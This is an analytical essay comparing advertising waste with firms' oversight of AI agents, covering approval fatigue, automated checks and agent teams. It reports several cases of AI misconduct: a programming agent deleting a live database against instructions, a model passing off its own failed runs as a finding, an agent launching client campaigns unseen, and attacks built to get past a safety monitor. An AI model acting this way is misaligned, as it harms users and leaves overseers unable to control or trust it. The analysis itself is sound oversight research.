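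| Scattered responsibility | Many companies, each with part of the records | Often fewer companies, and the firm can keep its own records |
| Competition for cheap reach | Agencies compete on price and number of impressions | Firms compete to produce more with fewer staff |

Volume is a much weaker excuse for not checking agents' actions than it was for not checking ads. No advertiser could have hired enough people to look at all its impressions, but a programmer who uses an agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. At ten seconds each, 200 approvals take 33 minutes.

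Firms using AI agents can also get evidence more easily than advertisers could. An agent that works inside a company's own systems can leave a record of every action, so the company doesn't need permission from four other businesses to read it. That advantage disappears when the agent belongs to a platform that also sells what the agent buys.

Competition may work much as it does in advertising, because a firm can easily count finished reports or computer programs and reward people for producing more of them, but needs longer to find out whether they were any good.

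### A rare, very large loss

The biggest difference is in the stakes. If an agent has a 2 percent chance of making a $5 error on each task, such as ordering the wrong printer paper, the expected loss is $0.10 per task. Paying someone $3 to review each task would cost more than it saves, even if the reviewer caught every error.

If the agent also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a $1 million error, such as sending a payment to a criminal's account, the expected loss rises by $10, to $10.10. The $3 review is then worth its cost if it prevents more than about 30 percent of that loss.

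A firm that gives the agent 10,000 tasks a year can't tell from its ordinary records whether the large risk exists, because either way it will see about 200 small errors that cost $1,000 in total. If the risk does exist, 90 percent of such firms (0.99999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times) would still get through the year without a million-dollar error, and they could conclude that they had saved $30,000 by not reviewing anything. Across all such firms, the large errors would cost an average of $100,000 per firm.

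Waiting for more data hardly helps. A $3 review that catches every error breaks even when there are 2.9 errors of $1 million each in every million tasks. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower, the firm would need about a million tasks without such an error. That would take a century, and the firm would have replaced the agent many times by then.

Impressions don't have this problem, because an advertiser can lose only the fraction of a cent it paid for each one, apart from any embarrassment about where the ad ran. A small random sample can therefore give a good estimate of the total waste, since no single impression outside the sample could change the total much.

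A firm can make an agent's work more like ad buying by limiting what the agent can do. If the payment system blocks the agent after it has sent $5,000 in a day, the rare error costs at most $5,000 and adds only $0.05 to the expected loss. The $3 review is then a waste of money again. The damage from a deleted database or a leaked customer file is harder to limit.

### Agents that buy advertising

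AI agents take over work that people still did in automated ad buying, such as choosing audiences and sellers, and setting up and adjusting campaigns. The older software still bids on individual impressions. No language model is fast enough to answer an offer before the auction closes, according to an interview in Digiday's *The case against AI agents for programmatic ad buying*.

The agency Butler/Till tested this between December 2025 and January 2026 on a campaign for Geloso, a brewer. Staff wrote the brief, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model passed the requirements to an agent at PubMatic, the selling platform. PubMatic's agent proposed ad space, Butler/Till's staff approved it, and PubMatic's ordinary systems bought it. Supply-chain fees fell by 82 percent, the campaign delivered 40 percent more impressions, and the average CPM fell by 30 percent, according to Digiday's *Butler/Till’s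 first agentic media buying tests cut media and supply chain costs* (2026).

Most of that gain probably came from leaving out the buying platform rather than from clever choices by the agents. If fees would normally have taken 29 percent of the budget, as in the ANA's 2023 study, cutting them by 82 percent leaves 95 cents of each dollar for ads instead of 71. That buys a third more impressions at the same price per impression.

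Jounce Media audited the campaign and found that less than 1 percent of it ran on made-for-advertising sites. The advertisers in the ANA's benchmark, most of whom presumably still used human buyers, spent 1.1 percent on such sites in early 2026. The agents seem to have avoided these sites about as well as careful human buyers do, though part of the campaign ran on connected television, where such sites don't exist. Butler/Till didn't disclose the budget, and PubMatic benefits if agencies stop using buying platforms.

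Butler/Till's next test was a four-week audio campaign bought directly from the broadcaster iHeartMedia. The CPM was 42 percent below what the advertiser usually paid for direct purchases. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Faster Buying Won't Fix Programmatic Waste* that the campaign cost less than $10,000 and had no control group. Both tests were too small to show whether agents buy more waste than people do, and neither produced evidence about sales.

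One ad technology firm used an AI agent to run clients' campaigns for two days, then went back to using people. In Digiday's *'We got scared'*, an anonymous executive describes how the agent read clients' orders, then set up, launched and began adjusting their campaigns without the clients knowing. The agent worked, but it spent a few thousand dollars in one go, and the staff started to wonder what would happen if it made a mistake over a weekend, such as if it "accidentally added a zero."

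That firm gave up the agent without having lost anything, while advertisers kept buying after years of known losses. Unlike those advertisers, it could have been put out of business by a single error. It would also have had to cover any overspending itself, whereas an agency that fills a campaign with junk is spending its client's money.

Other companies have the same fear but are going ahead with limits. An executive at the agency KSM worried that an agent could "blow a quarter's worth of budget in a weekend", according to Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*. The drug company Bayer sets spending caps and wants a person to oversee the software. Caps prevent sudden overspending but not the familiar waste, because an agent can stay within its budget and still spend it on worthless pages.

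Attitudes seem to be changing quickly. Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* (2025) reports that agency executives at a conference in December 2025 broadly agreed that agents should not handle the transaction itself. By the following May, the clothing retailer Duluth Trading Company and Butler/Till were explaining at the same conference how they already bought ads with agents, according to Digiday (2026).

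Marketers express more caution in surveys. StackAdapt, an ad-buying platform, found that 90 percent of marketers were comfortable with AI that makes suggestions but only 50 percent with AI that acts by itself (Rijo, 2026, *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*). But stated comfort is a poor guide to what marketers will tolerate, since they also said in surveys for years that they were unhappy with digital media and kept buying it.

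In DoubleVerify's surveys, the share of marketers using outside AI bidding rose by 8 percentage points in a year, but the ten hours a week that marketers spent on manual adjustments fell by only 14 minutes. If the whole saving came from the new users, they saved almost three hours a week each, on average. But the two surveys questioned different people, so the 14-minute difference could be chance, and it's possible that nobody saved any time.

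A marketer could spend all ten hours of manual work moving money between campaigns without looking at a website, so the figure doesn't show how much checking people do. DoubleVerify also sells bidding software, so it benefits from showing both that AI is spreading and that people still waste time on manual work. Rijo notes that the company's report doesn't define "decision-maker" and that most of its charts omit the number of respondents.

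Google recently changed its bidding software in a way that could cause losses a spending cap wouldn't stop. Campaigns with limited budgets now move closer to the target the advertiser has set. Suppose an advertiser has set a target of $10 per customer, but the software has been finding customers for $5, so a budget of $10,000 has brought in 2,000 customers. If the cost rises all the way to $10, the advertiser gets only 1,000, and its report still shows a campaign on budget and on target.

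Poulain argues in *Google's Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem* that advertisers shouldn't treat such software as their own employee, because Google also runs the marketplace and earns more when they spend more. Poulain works for an agency that sells the human expertise the article recommends. Google announced the change in advance, so an attentive advertiser could lower its target to $5, but one that had left everything to the software might not notice.

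### What people approve

The best evidence on how closely people check agents comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative, because researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session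 to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so programmers who could destroy months of their own work may well be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that it had built. Still, indifference alone can't easily explain the decline over a session, because the testers had nothing at stake at the start either.

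If the $3 review in the earlier example prevents only 13.6 percent of the expected $10.10 loss, it saves $1.37, which is less than it costs. The firm would be right to drop the review, even though the million-dollar risk is real. Inattentive reviewers can therefore make it look sensible to tolerate a risk even when it would be worth paying good reviewers to reduce it.

Many programmers have already stopped reviewing each action before an agent takes it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off, and 62 percent of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. These users may still be watching the agent work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when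 something looks wrong.

People also pay more attention to some decisions than others. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. Approving a plan is a single decision about a whole piece of work, much as approving a website is a single decision about every ad that will run there. Human review seems to work better at that level, although an agent can still run a disastrous command while carrying out a good plan.

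Programmers don't always review finished code either. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026) of more than 1,100 programmers, 96 percent said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it has an interest in showing that too little code is checked. Still, the answers resemble those of advertisers, who considered fraud a serious problem but did little to look for it.

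### Teams of agents

Firms can also split a task among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether responsibility gets lost between the agents, as it did between advertisers, agencies and platforms.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, sending a patient home costs $500, and an untreated case is fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Staying within budget meant missing at least half the cases.

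The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated each setup about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's software missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two other models but only 1 and 5 points with the remaining two.

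A hospital that watched only its costs would have preferred the team's software, since treating fewer patients is cheaper.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they found it. They often treated the problem as outside their assigned part. Statistically controlling for these three behaviors eliminated 84 percent of the gap.

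Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's work. Advertisers had no one with that kind of responsibility and power over their losses.

The result was weaker when the agents built a program to recommend news articles. Mythos Preview's team did only 3 points worse than the single agent, and the missing tests and fixes clearly explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models and chose tasks where earlier research had found a gap. They show that agents can lose track of a shared responsibility, but not how often this happens in ordinary business.

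### Work that looks finished

Poor research or design may never be noticed unless an expert looks at it, whereas a missed sepsis case eventually shows up as a sick patient.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Experts on its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

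A model running an experiment on other models set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the other models could do. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt this false finding.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models in a November round met the standard for employees either, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a demanding employer, and many firms would accept less. Epoch also hands over work when a model is good enough. It now partly automates making simple charts, a task it dropped from the test because a model usually got it right the first time.

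As models improve, their remaining faults may become harder to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that their weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Advertisers dropped made-for-advertising sites partly because people could recognize them by sight, but nobody can list similar signs for a well-written report that misses the main point.

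The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who used the AI. In a *Harvard Business Review* article, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) reported a survey of 1,150 American office workers about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks good but is of little use. Forty percent said they had received some in the past month. They reported spending almost two hours dealing with each case, and the researchers valued the time lost at $186 a month per affected worker. These figures rest on workers' own estimates, and BetterUp, the company behind the survey, sells workplace coaching. But if the figures are roughly right, the loss appears in the firm's accounts only as ordinary wages.

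### Courts and firms that wanted people back

Firms have not tolerated everything. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, two law firms filed a brief in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. A lawyer at one firm had used AI to prepare an outline, lawyers at the other firm worked it into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. In May 2025 a court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

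Responsibility was spread out here much as it was in advertising, but the court didn't accept that as an excuse. It held the lawyers who filed the brief responsible for its contents, whoever or whatever had written them. The judge and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to find mistakes in a court filing, whereas nobody selling ads wants the buyer to discover that they were worthless.

In the same year, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government that contained invented references. The government had apparently missed them, and an outside academic noticed them only after the report was published. This suggests that many similar reports with fewer readers still contain errors.

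Some companies brought back staff after turning to AI for customer service. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service employees. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna started hiring people again so that customers could always reach one, though it kept the AI assistant for much of the work. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts linked to a new voice bot after the employees' union said that calls were increasing. In both cases customers could notice bad service and complain about it.

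In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it not to change anything. Replit responded by separating live databases from the ones the agent works on.

That is a better remedy than a firmer instruction, and Brinsa (2026) makes the same point about advertising in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*. An executive at the agency group WPP Media had said that a person should be involved in every task, and Brinsa asks whether the software enforces this. In *When the Ad Writes Itself* (2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb recommends that advertisers define what an agent may do, set rules for its decisions and specify when a person must step in. The firm compares this to the way advertisers already delegate to their agencies. But advertisers had contracts with their agencies throughout the years in which they lost track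 of their money, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

These failures show that firms and courts can react within months when an outsider notices an error and a particular company is held responsible. But because all of them became public, they don't show how often firms tolerate less visible failures.

### Checking by other models

Advertisers could not afford to have people check every impression, but firms that use agents can have a second model check their work for much less than $3.

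In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

Suppose such a check costs two cents per task and catches 89 percent of all losses. If the agent makes only $5 errors, the check saves about nine cents per task. If the million-dollar risk exists as well, it saves about $9. Both savings exceed the cost, so the firm can justify the check without knowing whether the larger risk exists. Even with that risk, the remaining expected loss is about $1.11 per task, too little to justify adding a $3 human review. A firm with these risks could reasonably stop asking people to approve each action. If the possible damage were $10 million, though, the remaining loss would be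 about $11, and a careful human reviewer would be worth the money again. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. However, users chose the method themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

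An automated check can fail without the firm noticing. The safety firm Apollo Research designed attacks to get past Anthropic's check, which still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic improved it. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless commands the check would block, and people may turn off a check that interrupts them too often. If the same kind of model does the work and checks it, both may make the same mistake, just as two similar bot filters miss the same bots.

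This check screens for dangerous actions, such as deleting data or sending files to outsiders, but the larger problem is that it doesn't measure the quality of the work. A firm could therefore eliminate most of its catastrophic risk and still pay for a lot of mediocre work.

### People who make the comparison themselves

Some advertisers already expect AI agents to continue the waste in automated ad buying. Paras Shah, who runs digital media at the paper company Georgia-Pacific, told Digiday that an agent automates a repetitive task, so any waste in the task continues. He says in Digiday's *‘Waste in the system’* that the company won't use buying agents until it has cleaned up its supply of ad space. It has cut about 80 percent of the more than 30 selling platforms it used. Its price per thousand ad impressions fell by 17 to 44 percent, depending on the brand, according to Brinsa.

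Ian Maxwell, head of the firm Converge, told Digiday that buying agents won't fix a market that rewards its participants for different outcomes. MediaPost's *After 10 Years Trying To Fix Programmatic, AI Could Waste It All* (2026) predicts that AI could undo ten years of progress in 12 months. There is no evidence yet of waste on that scale, and the prediction fits poorly with how carefully most advertisers are limiting their agents' budgets. Mateusz Jędrocha of the ad technology firm Adlook argues, however, that agents are most valuable when they do something different from what people do now. Butler/Till's first test partly supports him, because it saved money by bypassing an intermediary that people normally use.

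Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more general version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, but does much less for goals they can't. A police force, for example, might use it to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. At first people notice the difference and correct the measure. As the systems become more capable and harder to understand, people lose that ability, and the figures keep improving while the real results get worse.

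Christiano was writing about society as a whole, but advertising is a small example of the first stage. AI-generated pages outscored ordinary ones on the measures advertisers had chosen. Made-for-advertising sites also scored well, but people still noticed them, which is evidence against the later stage so far.

Mediocre work by an AI agent largely fails to meet the conditions under which advertisers acted. People may not recognize it, no software reliably detects it, and the employee who passed it on would look worse for admitting it. Firms will therefore probably tolerate such work for longer than runaway spending or deleted databases, which they fear even before anything goes wrong.

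A firm could still estimate its losses by checking a random sample of the work. Paying an expert $50 an hour to spend an hour on each of 100 pieces would cost $5,000. If 30 were unusable, then probably between 21 and 39 percent of all the work is unusable. The firm would already have the files, so, unlike an advertiser, it wouldn't need anyone's permission to check them.
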